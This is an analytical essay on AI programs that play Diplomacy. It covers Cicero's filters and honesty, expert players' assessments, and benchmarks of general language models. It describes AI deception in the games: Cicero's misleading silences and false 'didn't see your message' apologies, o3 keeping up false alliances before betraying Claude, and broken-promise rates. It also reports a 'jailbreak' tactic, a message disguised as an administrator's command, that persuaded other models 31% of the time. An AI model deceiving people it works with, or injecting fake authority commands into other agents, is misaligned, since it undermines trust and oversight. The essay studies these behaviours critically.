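Suppose Cicero is England and plans to enter Picardy. It expects 21% of the points if France attacks Burgundy and leaves Picardy open, but 16% if France stays at home to defend. In one candidate message, Cicero tells France that the English army is coming to Picardy. France would then defend with a probability of, say, 80%, and Cicero's expected score would be 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 16 = 17%. In another, Cicero asks what France has heard from Germany. This leaves the chance that France defends at 20%, so Cicero's expected score would be 0.8 × 21 + 0.2 × 16 = 20%.

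If the candidates' scores differ enough, Cicero discards the lowest ones, including the warning. The other filter should remove a third candidate, a promise that the army will stay in Belgium, because it contradicts the plan. Cicero sends France a friendly question about Germany. The question is entirely honest, and France leaves Picardy open.

In Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, Noam Brown says that Cicero "will strategically leave out information", such as the parts of a plan that involve an attack. It can also stop writing to a player. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* suggests that this happens when the filters reject every candidate message. Pleasant conversation about something else may mislead the victim more than silence, which may at least alert an experienced player.

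Goff told Vice that Cicero usually answered honestly if a player asked directly about its plans. Goff also said it performed better even when it openly told its victims it was attacking. But Goff gave no figures, and the researchers evidently thought such openness was risky, because they built a filter against it. Experts only modestly preferred the messages this filter accepted, so the benefit of keeping quiet may be small.

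*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* also quotes the writer Gwern's broader argument that honesty is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. Suppose Cicero can propose either of two alliances to Italy and would sincerely begin either one. In one, Italy moves its armies west and leaves Venice empty. Cicero's value function has learned from many games that a neighbour's empty centres are valuable, so it may rate that alliance higher. Two turns later, Cicero calculates that taking Venice is its best move. Each message matched Cicero's plan at the time, but the result resembles a trap. Cicero's design means this could happen, though nobody has measured how often it did.

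### How often people lie

The best record of lying among human players is in *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020), a study of 17,289 messages from players recruited from the Diplomacy community. Senders marked whether each message was meant to be truthful, and recipients marked whether they believed it. The labels record what senders intended when they wrote, so a sincere promise that the sender later broke does not count as a lie.

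Senders marked about 5% of the messages as lies, and recipients were bad at spotting them, with an F-score of about 0.23 out of 1. If recipients suspected lies about as often as senders told them, they caught fewer than one in four, and more than three quarters of their suspicions were wrong.

People also lie about things other than moves. Cicero's intents consist only of orders, so matching its messages to its intents cannot prevent a false excuse like the one about the girlfriend.

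The dataset supports the claim that Diplomacy players mostly tell the truth, but it doesn't show that lies are unimportant. A player who lies in 5% of 130 messages, about the number Cicero sent per game, tells six or seven lies. One believable lie before a decisive attack may help more than 100 honest messages about routine moves.

### Whether an expert has to deceive

Cicero's developers say strong players succeed mainly by being reliable. MetaAI_Official wrote that the best players lie "very infrequently" because lying destroys the trust they have built. Brown told Popular Science that beginners see Diplomacy as a game about deception, while experienced players see it as a game about trust.

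Goff gives the most detailed version of this argument. When attacking somebody, Goff usually sees no point in denying it, because the victim will find out within minutes anyway and will remember that Goff told the truth. When Goff later promises that player peace, the promise is believable. Nobody could rely on it if Goff made the same promise before every attack. Goff sees stabbing as a last resort, though one that strong players sometimes use, and wrote in a remark quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, "I always feel like I fail when I have to do it".

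These people all helped build Cicero, and Meta was promoting its honesty as a strength. Goff may also be more cooperative than most champions. Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, is quoted in *We need to talk about Cicero* as saying that "top level players pick their moments to be ruthless". *More Victories, Less Cooperation* likewise concludes that a program that has truly mastered the game must be able to use communication to deceive as well as to persuade and negotiate.

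The two views are compatible, because one is about how often experts deceive and the other is about when. A reputation for honesty makes a rare betrayal more effective, since the victim does not expect it. DeepMind's contract-making agents that learned when to betray kept almost all their agreements and still won slightly more often than their opponents. A player can also stab an ally without lying, by saying nothing about the coming move.

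How much honesty helps a player also depends on the format. Cicero's league was anonymous, so a liar's reputation could not follow them into the next game. Its games stopped in the in-game year 1908, so a player betrayed on the final turn had no chance to retaliate. Goff's reasons for telling the truth are stronger at a tournament where the same people meet year after year.

In *AI already 'skilled' at deception; should we be worried?*, Aron quotes Park as finding it "very suspicious" that Cicero could be in the top 10% and largely honest, because players gain an advantage by betraying allies at pivotal moments. But Cicero did betray allies, since it could drop a promise for a small expected gain. It also had strong tactics, which can explain good results without skilful lying.

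*We need to talk about Cicero* makes a similar mistake when it argues that Cicero's mixture of honesty and deception must be close to the best one because the program did so well. A player with excellent moves can win despite lying too much or too little.

The developers' evidence that honesty made Cicero stronger is also limited. Brown says that early versions were more deceptive and did poorly, and that filters against lying improved them. Adam Lerer, another developer, explains in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* that Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying". Lying may therefore have failed because the program could not tell which lies would help it in the long run. In the simulated games against six Ciceros, a version without intents or filters scored practically the same as the full program. This result gives no sign that the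 controls on Cicero's messages made it stronger, though the games did not involve people.

Cicero's honesty is therefore not evidence for or against its playing at expert level. Good experts rarely lie, and a player who can win without lying deserves full credit for the wins. But expert negotiation includes choosing the few moments when deception is worth the lost trust. Goff tells the truth after considering how a lie would hurt him later in the game, whereas Cicero tells the truth about its moves because Meta gives its language model the real plan, and it cannot choose when to lie.

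## What expert players report

Scores measure how often a program succeeds, but not whether it played well or its opponents were careless. A strong player who studies the games can judge that, and may notice faults even in games where the program did well. However, most published expert opinion on Cicero comes from people who helped build it.

Andrew Goff, Markus Zijlstra and Karthik Konath co-wrote the Cicero paper with Brown and colleagues. Goff has won three world championships, and Konath won the European championship in 2024. Zijlstra, who comments on games online as CaptainMeme, captained the team that won the 2020 webDiplomacy World Cup. Meta therefore had excellent advice, but the experts who know Cicero best are not independent of the project.

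### Praise and admitted faults

At the launch, Goff said Cicero's most impressive quality was its ability to show empathy and build rapport while pursuing its strategic aims. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* also quotes him calling it ruthless, patient and "surprisingly human". In videos on Meta AI's project page, Goff and two of the developers discuss Cicero's patience, choice of allies and use of honesty.

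Goff was critical in his 2020 review of SearchBot's games, giving scores as low as 2 out of 10 and pointing out specific blunders. But Meta chose which of his remarks to publish in 2022, and these describe general qualities that are hard to check against a game.

The praise for Cicero's rapport fits poorly with its low success at persuading people in the 24 later games. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* calls its communication "transactional" because Cicero relies on a good plan, whereas top human players build an alliance. Meta said league players often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people. The people surveyed after the later games were much less positive, though knowing about the program may have put them off.

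Noam Brown was more open about Cicero's faults in his 2025 interview with Latent Space, where he said that its messages were fine about 99% of the time but occasionally bizarre. For example, if a player mentioned something Cicero had written earlier, Cicero might deny writing it and accuse the player of lying. The message was still in the chat, but too far back for the language model to read.

Brown recalls that people dismissed this, assuming the other player was tired, drunk or teasing them. Because they were not looking for a program, their failure to complain is weak evidence that Cicero's conversation was good.

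### One expert against six copies

*Expert Diplomacy Player vs CICERO AI* (Zijlstra, 2022), a 90-minute video released the day Meta announced Cicero, shows Zijlstra playing against six copies of it. The video includes every message, with his commentary. Marginal Revolution called him a professional player and noted that he treated the copies as "6 other very good players". The post did not mention that Zijlstra had worked on Cicero, so readers could mistake his compliment for an outsider's.

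*On the Diplomacy AI* describes how Zijlstra, playing Russia, sent too few units north and soon had nowhere to expand. He and Austria had agreed to stay out of Galicia, which lies between them. When Austria did not answer his messages one turn, he feared a stab and moved into Galicia. The war that followed almost destroyed Russia. Then Italy stabbed Austria, Austria made about three wrong guesses in a single turn, and Zijlstra won another guess that was close to a coin flip.

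From about spring 1904, Zijlstra began asking himself what a program would do. The copies of Cicero sometimes threatened revenge, such as giving their centres to a rival, but rarely carried it out. He could therefore attack whenever he saw an opening, and he won the game. A reader of the post noticed that some copies had missed chances to take centres, including Rumania and London, on the final turn. This is weak evidence against the developers' view that Cicero handles endgames well.

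One lucky win is weak evidence of who is stronger. The game is more useful as an example of how an expert can exploit Cicero after recognising it, which the anonymous league could not test.

Cicero's planning relies on the other players not knowing which player it is. Its search assumes they expect it to follow human habits about as closely as a typical person does, but it chooses its own moves with a much lower λ, which ties it less closely to those habits. If everyone knew which player was Cicero, its developers could change that assumption so that its moves would be more varied and harder to exploit. The video therefore shows a weakness of the version that played in the league, but a version prepared for opponents who can identify it might do better.

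### An argument about France

Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the video that Cicero was mediocre at tactics and "lousy at strategy". One of Cicero's developers, who had come third in that year's North American championship, disagreed in the comments on Mowshowitz's blog. The developer said expert players generally found Cicero's tactics and strategy extremely strong, "perhaps expert level", and its dialogue less strong.

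The two then argued about one turn, in which France had moved a fleet to the Irish Sea and attacked Belgium. Mowshowitz thought France should have combined the fleet move with a convoy to land an army in London or Wales. The developer answered that France needed three armies at home against a hostile Germany, and that the fleet could convoy an army to Liverpool on the next turn.

The developer also asked another expert, not named in the comment, who preferred the attack on Belgium because it would take a centre from Germany, France's main competitor. The expert thought a landing in England would probably just make England disband units in Scandinavia that did not threaten France. But the expert considered the convoy to Wales reasonable and would not have attacked Belgium every time.

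This exchange is more informative than general praise because any strong player can check the reasoning against the position. Mowshowitz added the objections to his post. Cicero's move was at least defensible, but one move does not show how well Cicero plays over a whole game. The developer offered to have Meta's programs play Mowshowitz without conversation and to publish every move, which would have been a better test of tactics. Mowshowitz instead played a few game years on webDiplomacy, apparently against an older program that Meta had not built.

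### Players with no tie to Meta

The most enthusiastic outsider is a player called Sploack, who described Diplodocus in a video comment as the best no-press player in existence, "or at least in the top 5". This fits Diplodocus's first place in the 200-game tournament, but it is one opinion, which the same developer chose to quote, and it concerns only the game without conversation.

Strong players who met Cicero in the league and later learned it was an AI would be the best witnesses, because they faced it under normal conditions and could compare it with the people in the same games. But the clearest public account from a league opponent comes from the self-described weak player who had beaten Cicero twice and who took part in the question session with MetaAI_Official.

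*More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports that Cicero won nearly every game, "including against top players", which provides some independent support. But those players faced several copies of Cicero at once, so the result does not show that a single copy would beat six experts.

Independent experts may disagree, as the three who reviewed Diplodocus's games did, so a single expert's overall verdict should count for less than a specific observation that others can check.

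### Diplodocus's strange openings

Zijlstra, who played in Meta's no-press games, saw Diplodocus use plans that experienced players usually avoid. His account includes many such observations and appears with other stories of surprising AI behaviour in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

Germany normally relies on armies because it has neighbours on several sides. Diplodocus instead built mainly fleets early in the game and used them to attack Scandinavia. Fleets cannot move inland, so this left Germany's western border weak. Most players of France could have attacked it but did not, because they saw a German navy as no threat. Zijlstra says the plan was extremely effective.

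In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres early on, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered support for Austrian units that did not need it. Zijlstra took this as an offer of friendship, started cooperating and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched what Zijlstra calls a "crippling attack".

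Diplodocus also gave up centres that people would sacrifice almost anything to keep. As England, it once abandoned all its home centres and so could not build new units. It later recovered and finished in a very strong position.

These stories help explain results that can't be explained by a score alone. They also qualify an expert's criticism that Diplodocus-High made little effort to cooperate. At least once, it won a suspicious neighbour's trust using only orders, although it then used that trust to stab the neighbour.

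Dharna and colleagues attribute the risky play to the program's training, which taught it to maximise its average score. Suppose a cautious German opening earns 20% of the points every time, while the naval opening earns 45% in six games out of ten and nothing in the other four. The naval opening averages 27%, so the program will choose it. People often prefer the safer result. Zijlstra says experience teaches players to wait, see who is friendly and then join that player, which makes their results more consistent.

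But Zijlstra remembered these examples because they were striking, and he does not say how often each plan failed. His opinion of individual games also varied. Hood reports in *Zijlstra in Ridiculous Dip Game* that Zijlstra called one game "ridiculous", partly because of how Meta's program played. The naval opening may become less effective as players learn to attack Germany from the west.

### Cicero's silences and excuses

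Zijlstra noticed that Cicero often stopped writing to a player once it had settled on a plan that would hurt or annoy them, because its filters rejected every honest message about the plan. The same could happen when an ally turned down Cicero's preferred proposal and suggested one that was worse for Cicero.

This casts doubt on Mowshowitz's reading of the game against six copies of Cicero. He thought Austria's silence was probably a bug, since a program has no reason to stop talking, and that Zijlstra was wrong to take it as a warning. But if silence often meant Cicero was planning something unwelcome, Zijlstra's fear was reasonable. An opponent who knew this habit could use it to predict attacks.

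If Cicero was still seeking the player's cooperation, it often began the next turn by apologising, saying it had not seen their message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero did not repeat it to the same person. Players often accepted the move as a mistake and continued the alliance, and Cicero kept its gains.

Dharna and colleagues present this as a strategy that Cicero learned through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a higher score). Zijlstra's own explanation is that the language model imitated the apologies people often write after a silence. This explanation is more modest and fits Cicero's design better. The filters and the imitation happened to work well together, but this does not show that Cicero planned the silence and the excuse as one trick.

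Dharna and colleagues also describe Diplodocus and Cicero as playing at "superhuman levels". Zijlstra's stories do not support this for Cicero. The tournament results do not establish it for Diplodocus, because its lead over the best human players was within the margin of error.

### What Zijlstra copied

Zijlstra says Diplodocus raised the level of skill possible in no-press Diplomacy and changed how he plays. When under attack, he now pushes for areas that are easy to hold, mainly Scandinavia and Iberia, even if this means giving up home centres. He also looks early for an ally who will let him take such an area. As Germany, for instance, he tries to work with France.

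He found this generally effective and says it helped him match the program's performance "for a long time" in one tournament. Meta's published ranking does not name the human players, so readers cannot check his result. But his account shows that at least one expert had time to study Diplodocus and adapt to it.

Zijlstra has not adopted the program's full naval opening. He suspects that it would improve experienced players' average scores, including his own, but he dislikes the thought of throwing away games in which he would otherwise do well.

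Dharna and colleagues cite research showing that human Go play improved after AlphaGo, but their only evidence for Diplomacy is Zijlstra's experience. That experience suggests that Diplodocus found ideas useful to an expert, which is a higher standard than beating casual players. The program still may not have been better than Zijlstra overall, since people can learn good ideas from weaker players.

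### Noam Brown's rise

Brown also credits a program with improving his play. He won the 2025 world championship in San Francisco, was runner-up at the Diplomacy Broadcast Network Invitational in 2023 and 2026, and placed third at the Virtual Diplomacy Championship in 2024.

When Brown began working on Diplomacy in 2019, he expected success to take a decade, according to a news article that the USC Institute for Creative Technologies reposted. He had to learn the game well enough to tell whether an unusual move was brilliant or a bug. He played in tournaments, watched tutorials and commentary, and also learned from the program's unusual moves. He told Latent Space that he did not use Cicero during the world championship, but that taking inspiration from its play had helped him.

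It is impossible to say how much Cicero helped Brown win the 2025 world championship. He kept playing after Meta released Cicero, and the show notes for *Interview with Noam Brown, WDC Champion 2025* (Kaner and Amby, 2025) mention four world championships he had attended. He also had to negotiate face to face, which Cicero cannot do. His title makes his opinion of Diplomacy programs more valuable, but it does not show how well Cicero plays.

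Brown has been more cautious about general-purpose language models. In June 2025, while working at OpenAI, he said he had not tested its reasoning models on Diplomacy but thought the game would make a great benchmark. His understanding from other people's early tests was that the models "don't do very well right now". The models have improved greatly since then.

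## General-purpose language models at the board

Cicero and Diplodocus can only play Diplomacy. Since 2024, researchers have also tried general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models have no separate planner like Cicero's. They produce both their orders and their messages as text in reply to a description of the position.

### Turning the board into text

A language model remembers nothing from one request to the next, apart from what the new request contains. To play a game that lasts dozens of turns, it needs a program that describes the board, keeps its notes and passes on its orders. Researchers call such a program a harness. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, present one that works with almost any language model. A turn goes roughly like this:

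1. The harness describes the board in words. For each of the model's units, it lists the neighbouring regions, the nearest enemy units and the nearest centres to capture.
2. It adds the model's goals, its private diary, its current view of each rival and the orders from recent turns.
3. All seven models write messages at the same time, to one player, several or everybody. The harness delivers the messages, and the models write again.
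4. After each round of messages, every model rates each rival on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.
5. Each model writes its orders, with a list of all its legal moves in front of it.
6. The harness checks the answer. If the model takes more than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the harness tries again. If that fails too, the unit stays where it is.

The diary serves as the model's memory. If a model notes in 1903 that Russia broke a promise, it can still read the note in 1908, when Cicero would probably no longer have access to the conversation.

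The negotiation is more rigid than in a human game. In the main experiments, each turn has three rounds of negotiation, so England can make an offer, France can ask for more and England can accept before negotiation ends. Cicero and its opponents in the 2022 league exchanged about 18 messages per turn and could reply whenever they liked.

A model also depends on the description being right. The published example, for an Italian army in Venice, names Tyrolia as one of the nearest supply centres, but Tyrolia is not a supply centre on the standard map. The mistake may be only in the illustration. If the harness gave models such descriptions, some of their wasted moves were due to incorrect information.

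### Every's exhibition

In June 2025, the online publication Every streamed such games on Twitch as *AI Diplomacy*, with 18 models taking turns to fill the seven places. Each model could send up to five messages per negotiation phase. Alexander Duffy, who built *AI Diplomacy*, later led the work on *Democratizing Diplomacy*.

Every ran dozens of games, some lasting 36 hours. In one, DeepSeek's R1 opened with the unprompted threat "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before attacking, while Anthropic's Claude models tended to prefer peace even when it meant losing. Firstpost describes a game in which o3 persuaded Claude to abandon its ally, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the prospect of a four-way draw. o3 then betrayed Claude, eliminated it and won.

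These stories show that a general-purpose model can carry out a recognisable stab without special training, but they are weak evidence of how well it plays. Every's main conclusion was that the most successful models learned to lie and betray, but in a few dozen games each of the 18 models would have played perhaps 10 or 20 times, with different countries and opponents each time. The Claude model that o3 beat was also trying to share the result, whereas an experienced player would probably have asked why o3 should settle for a draw.

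### Twenty games as France

The experiments in *Democratizing Diplomacy* were more systematic. Each model played France in 20 full-press games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI. The games stopped after the game year 1925. Duffy and colleagues gave the models only basic instructions to see how they would play without coaching.

They did not use sum-of-squares scoring. A model's game score is

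years survived + centres owned + years left on the clock if it won.

The published scores fit this formula if the count of years starts at 1900. A model that survives to 1925 with five centres scores 25 + 5 = 30. One that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53, since the formula treats a winner as surviving to the end. A win in 1925 scores 43, one point more than a draw with 17 centres, while at the 2025 world championship a solo win was worth several times as much as a strong draw.

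The 2025 preprint of the same work, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), lists the scores of 12 models:

| Model playing France | Game score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
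| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

A France that survived with one seventh of the centres would score just under 30, so Gemma did about as well as its opponents. The leaders did much better. If o3 always survived and never won, its score would correspond to an average of 16 centres, though a mixture of early wins and weaker games could produce the same score.

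The margins are probably 95% ranges, because that reading fits the significance test that Duffy and colleagues report for o3 and Kimi-K2. If so, the first six models are too close to rank. Duffy and colleagues conclude that larger models play better, which holds for the extremes. But Llama 3.3, which they class as small at 70 billion parameters, scored at least as well as Qwen3, which has 235 billion.

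Testing a model over 20 games cost between $15 for Mistral Small and $250 for o3, or $0.75 to $12.50 per game. At these prices, researchers could run many more games, at least with the smaller models.

### Illegal orders and wasted turns

The models made mistakes that no expert would make. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid, although the harness had listed every legal move. At that rate, a model with ten units loses about one order per turn, which can be enough to make an attack that depends on two supports fail.

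They also left units standing still. With only basic instructions, Mistral Small ordered 58.9% of its units to hold. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions in three steps, making them more aggressive each time, and the final version described the units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". Holds fell to 24.1%. With the final version, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, compared with three out of ten before, a difference that is unlikely to be due to luck even with so few games.

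So a few paragraphs of advice can matter more than the choice between two leading models. The scores in the table depend on both the model and its instructions, and a model near the bottom might overtake one near the top if it had better instructions. The 2025 results therefore probably understate what the best models could have done with good instructions.

In a separate test, Devstral-Small gave more successful orders when the harness left out the record of earlier orders, which the model tended to copy. But leaving out the record also removes evidence that a human expert needs about who attacked whom and who kept their word.

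### o3 and Kimi-K2 with and without conversation

Duffy and colleagues noticed that other players stayed on good terms with o3 even when it had a large army, but not with Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. To see whether these friendships hurt o3's results by making it less likely to attack its allies, they ran the same test without conversation. o3 then beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time between equal models. With conversation, its lead was 0.65 points, which could easily be chance.

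The explanation is plausible, but the results don't establish it. Between the two formats, o3's lead changed by about 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points, calculated from the reported significance tests. The gap between the two models could therefore have been the same in both formats. The experiment does suggest that o3 chose better moves than Kimi-K2, which is a matter of tactics.

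In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion directly, using a game position set in 1920 in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over in one round of talks using a particular method. Mistral Small played the other six. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness almost never worked, while lies succeeded 11% of the time. The most effective method listed in the discussion was a "jailbreak", a message disguised as an administrator's command that the recipient had to obey, which succeeded 31% of the time.

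A human player would not take such a message seriously. Imitation programs similarly favored anyone who wrote to them often. Success in talking to a language model may come from exploiting its weaknesses, which differ from people's.

### How often the models broke promises

Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four models broke their word, in eight games per model. One copy of the language model GPT-4o picked out the promises France made, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. The table shows what share of each kind of promise the models broke.

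| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Gemini broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. Kimi-K2 made more promises to attack together, which all four models often broke, but this explains only a small part of the gap. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48%.

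Duffy and colleagues call these betrayals. The models kept the promises that limited them least, which they interpret as an emerging sense of strategic tradeoffs, but incompetence could produce the same pattern. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, and these models often did nothing. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write an order that names the right unit and the right move, and the models had the most trouble with support orders. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that tried to give support but got the notation wrong could be judged to have broken one.

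The judging is also uncertain. In a check on 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings agreed 84% of the time, which shows that the judge is fairly consistent with itself but not that a person would agree with it. The broken-promise rates here also can't be compared directly with Cicero's, because they are a share of promises, while the study of the 24 later games counted broken promises as a share of all messages.

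### Richelieu against the full Cicero

*Richelieu* (2024) describes a more elaborate player, which uses GPT-4 or a similar model for every decision and can play with or without conversation. On each turn, it first works out who its friends and enemies are and what they want. It then sets an intermediate goal, such as containing a power that is growing too fast, and looks up similar situations in its memory to see how such goals turned out. Finally, it negotiates and chooses its orders.

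Before replying to a message, Richelieu assesses whether the sender is lying and whether to deceive the sender in return. Cicero's planner does neither. Richelieu can therefore attempt the deliberate, well-timed lies that some experts consider part of the game, but the experiments do not show how well it times them.

The program improves by playing against itself and adding to a store of past positions, goals and results that it can consult. Its language model stays the same, and the program needs no records of human games.

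Richelieu met Cicero in full-press games, with Cicero's conversation switched on. The researchers gave three of the seven countries to one program and four to the other, at random:

| Countries played by Richelieu and Cicero | Richelieu's outright wins per country | Cicero's outright wins per country |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 6.83% | 6.03% |
| 3 and 4 | 6.70% | 6.10% |

The researchers typically ran 1,000 games per experiment. If they did so here, for 2,000 games in total, Richelieu's lead in outright wins could still be luck. Its lead is small but convincing when draws in which a program had the most centres are also counted. By that measure, Richelieu finished on top in about 61% of games when it controlled four countries and about 46% when it controlled three, compared with the 57% and 43% expected if the programs were equally strong.

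This Cicero's strength is also unclear. The main text does not specify how many computers it ran on, how long it could search, or whether it used the talkative setting from the league. Cicero also learned to predict people, so its model of human conversation may have misjudged opponents that write like GPT-4.

The researchers added Richelieu's parts one at a time, with three copies of the program playing against four Ciceros. GPT-4 by itself won 0.4% of games and lost all its centres, or the game, in 94.6%. Setting intermediate goals brought the largest single gain, raising the win rate from 0.7% to 3.3%. The negotiation steps then added half a percentage point, and memory and self-play together added almost three points. Here too, most of the improvement came from better planning rather than better negotiation, though adding the parts in a different order might change the result.

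### DipLLM against Cicero's moves

DipLLM, the language model trained to give orders in no-press games, shows how much special training can improve a language model's play. A player with ten units and 26 options for each has about 140 trillion possible sets of orders. DipLLM picks an order for one unit, adds it to the description, and moves on to the next, so it makes ten choices among 26 options instead of one among 140 trillion.

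Xu and colleagues trained it on games that DipNet played. A piKL search estimated the value of DipNet's possible orders, and the training pushed the language model towards orders that were both valuable and likely in human play. They then tested each part of the method against six DipNets:

| Version of the language model | Sum-of-squares score |
|---|---|
| All orders at once, no training | 0.2% |
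| All orders at once, with training | 0.8% |
| One unit at a time, no training | 9.9% |
| One unit at a time, with training | 29.4% |

An equal share would be 14.3%. Without training, the model was weaker than DipNet, a program from 2019, even when it could decide orders one unit at a time.

The comparison with Cicero needs care because Xu and colleagues tested two versions of it, neither of which could talk. In the main test, Cicero's policy network chose moves without its usual search. DipLLM averaged 23.0% in a mixed group of programs, and this reduced version of Cicero averaged 20.8%. In the other test, a single DipLLM played six Ciceros that did use search, and it still won more than one game in seven. That is the stronger result, since DipLLM used no search and needed only 10% to 20% of Cicero's time per turn.

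Even so, Cicero is not the best opponent for a test without conversation, because its value function suits games in which players make deals. DipLLM was not tested against Diplodocus, the strongest no-press program, so nobody knows whether DipLLM would beat it.

The claim that DipLLM used 1.5% of Cicero's training data is also weaker than it sounds. Xu and colleagues estimated the amount of data Cicero used from its number of processors. DipLLM also learned from DipNet, which was trained on a large collection of human games that the 1.5% excludes.

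Xu and colleagues also tried giving a language model Richelieu's techniques through instructions alone. It performed so poorly that they left it out of the main comparison. This is a reason to want an independent replication before trusting Richelieu's lead over Cicero, although the test lacked the self-play memory that was important to Richelieu's results.

### Rankings in 2026

The newest published ranking with identifiable scores is CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a mid-2026 listing of 15 models. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast with 58% each and Claude Opus 4.5 with 57%. GPT-5 on a minimal setting has 54%, and the lowest-scoring model has 31%. The listing has no explanation of what the percentages measure, how many games they are based on or who the opponents were.

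The scores, if sound, are surprising because o3 was by then more than a year old, yet only one newer model scored higher, by two points. Either language models had improved in general without getting much better at Diplomacy, or this test could no longer measure differences between good players.

In September 2026, an X user called sensho posted a chart that reportedly put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra far ahead in skill, with little lying, and Claude models highest in lies and betrayals. No public study seems to give the chart's method, number of games or definition of a lie. The chart's results for Claude are almost the opposite of Every's in 2025. The models may have changed, but broken promises are hard to count, so a different definition of a lie could also explain the gap. Until somebody publishes the games, the chart's claims about model behaviour are unverified, and it is not evidence of expert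 play.

There also appear to be no published Diplomacy results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the leading public models in December 2026. They may be far better at the game than o3 was. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, reports that current models can scheme together in secret in Blood on the Clocktower, another game of hidden loyalties, but are still limited in long-term strategy. Diplomacy demands a lot of both secret coordination and long-term strategy.

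### No common scale with people

All these rankings compare models with other models. Suppose someone turned them into Elo ratings, where a player's expected score against one opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

A model rated 1,600 should score 76% against one rated 1,400. The prediction would be the same if both ratings were 500 points higher, because it depends only on the difference. The ratings rank the models against each other, but the whole group could be as weak as beginners or stronger than world champions. Comparing the group with people requires some of the models to play people, or opponents whose results against people are known.

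Richelieu's wins over Cicero don't show that it would beat most people in a blitz league, as Cicero does. An earlier program, DORA, easily beat SearchBot, which had done well against people, but DORA was only an ordinary player when it faced people itself.

DipNet also allows a comparison between DipLLM and human experts, at least in games without conversation. DipLLM scored 29.4% against six DipNets, while the experts Doug Moore and Marvin Fried averaged 39.1% against the same kind of opposition in 2020. These scores suggest that DipLLM is weaker than these two leading tournament players, but the experts played only 35 games, the conditions may have differed, and skill at beating DipNet is a poor predictor of skill against other opponents.

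The gap is even wider when the game includes conversation. Li and colleagues gave language models situations from human games and found that they used a different mix of negotiating tactics from people. Training the models on human messages made their mix more similar. Nothing pushes models that talk mostly to each other toward human tactics, and a style that wins over Devstral-Small might irritate an experienced human ally.

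As of December 2026, no full-press games between a current general-purpose model and rated human players seem to have been published. The last large comparison with people is still Cicero's 40 league games, and the most recent of any size is a later set of 24 games that USC ISI describes, also with Cicero. The 2025 preprint of *Democratizing Diplomacy* listed play against humans as future work.

Most of the cost of such a test would be paying the human players. Running o3 for 40 games would cost about $500 at its 2025 price, and less if play stopped in game year 1908. Paying six people per game $70 each, the minimum that players received in the 24 later games, would cost $16,800, and experts might want more.
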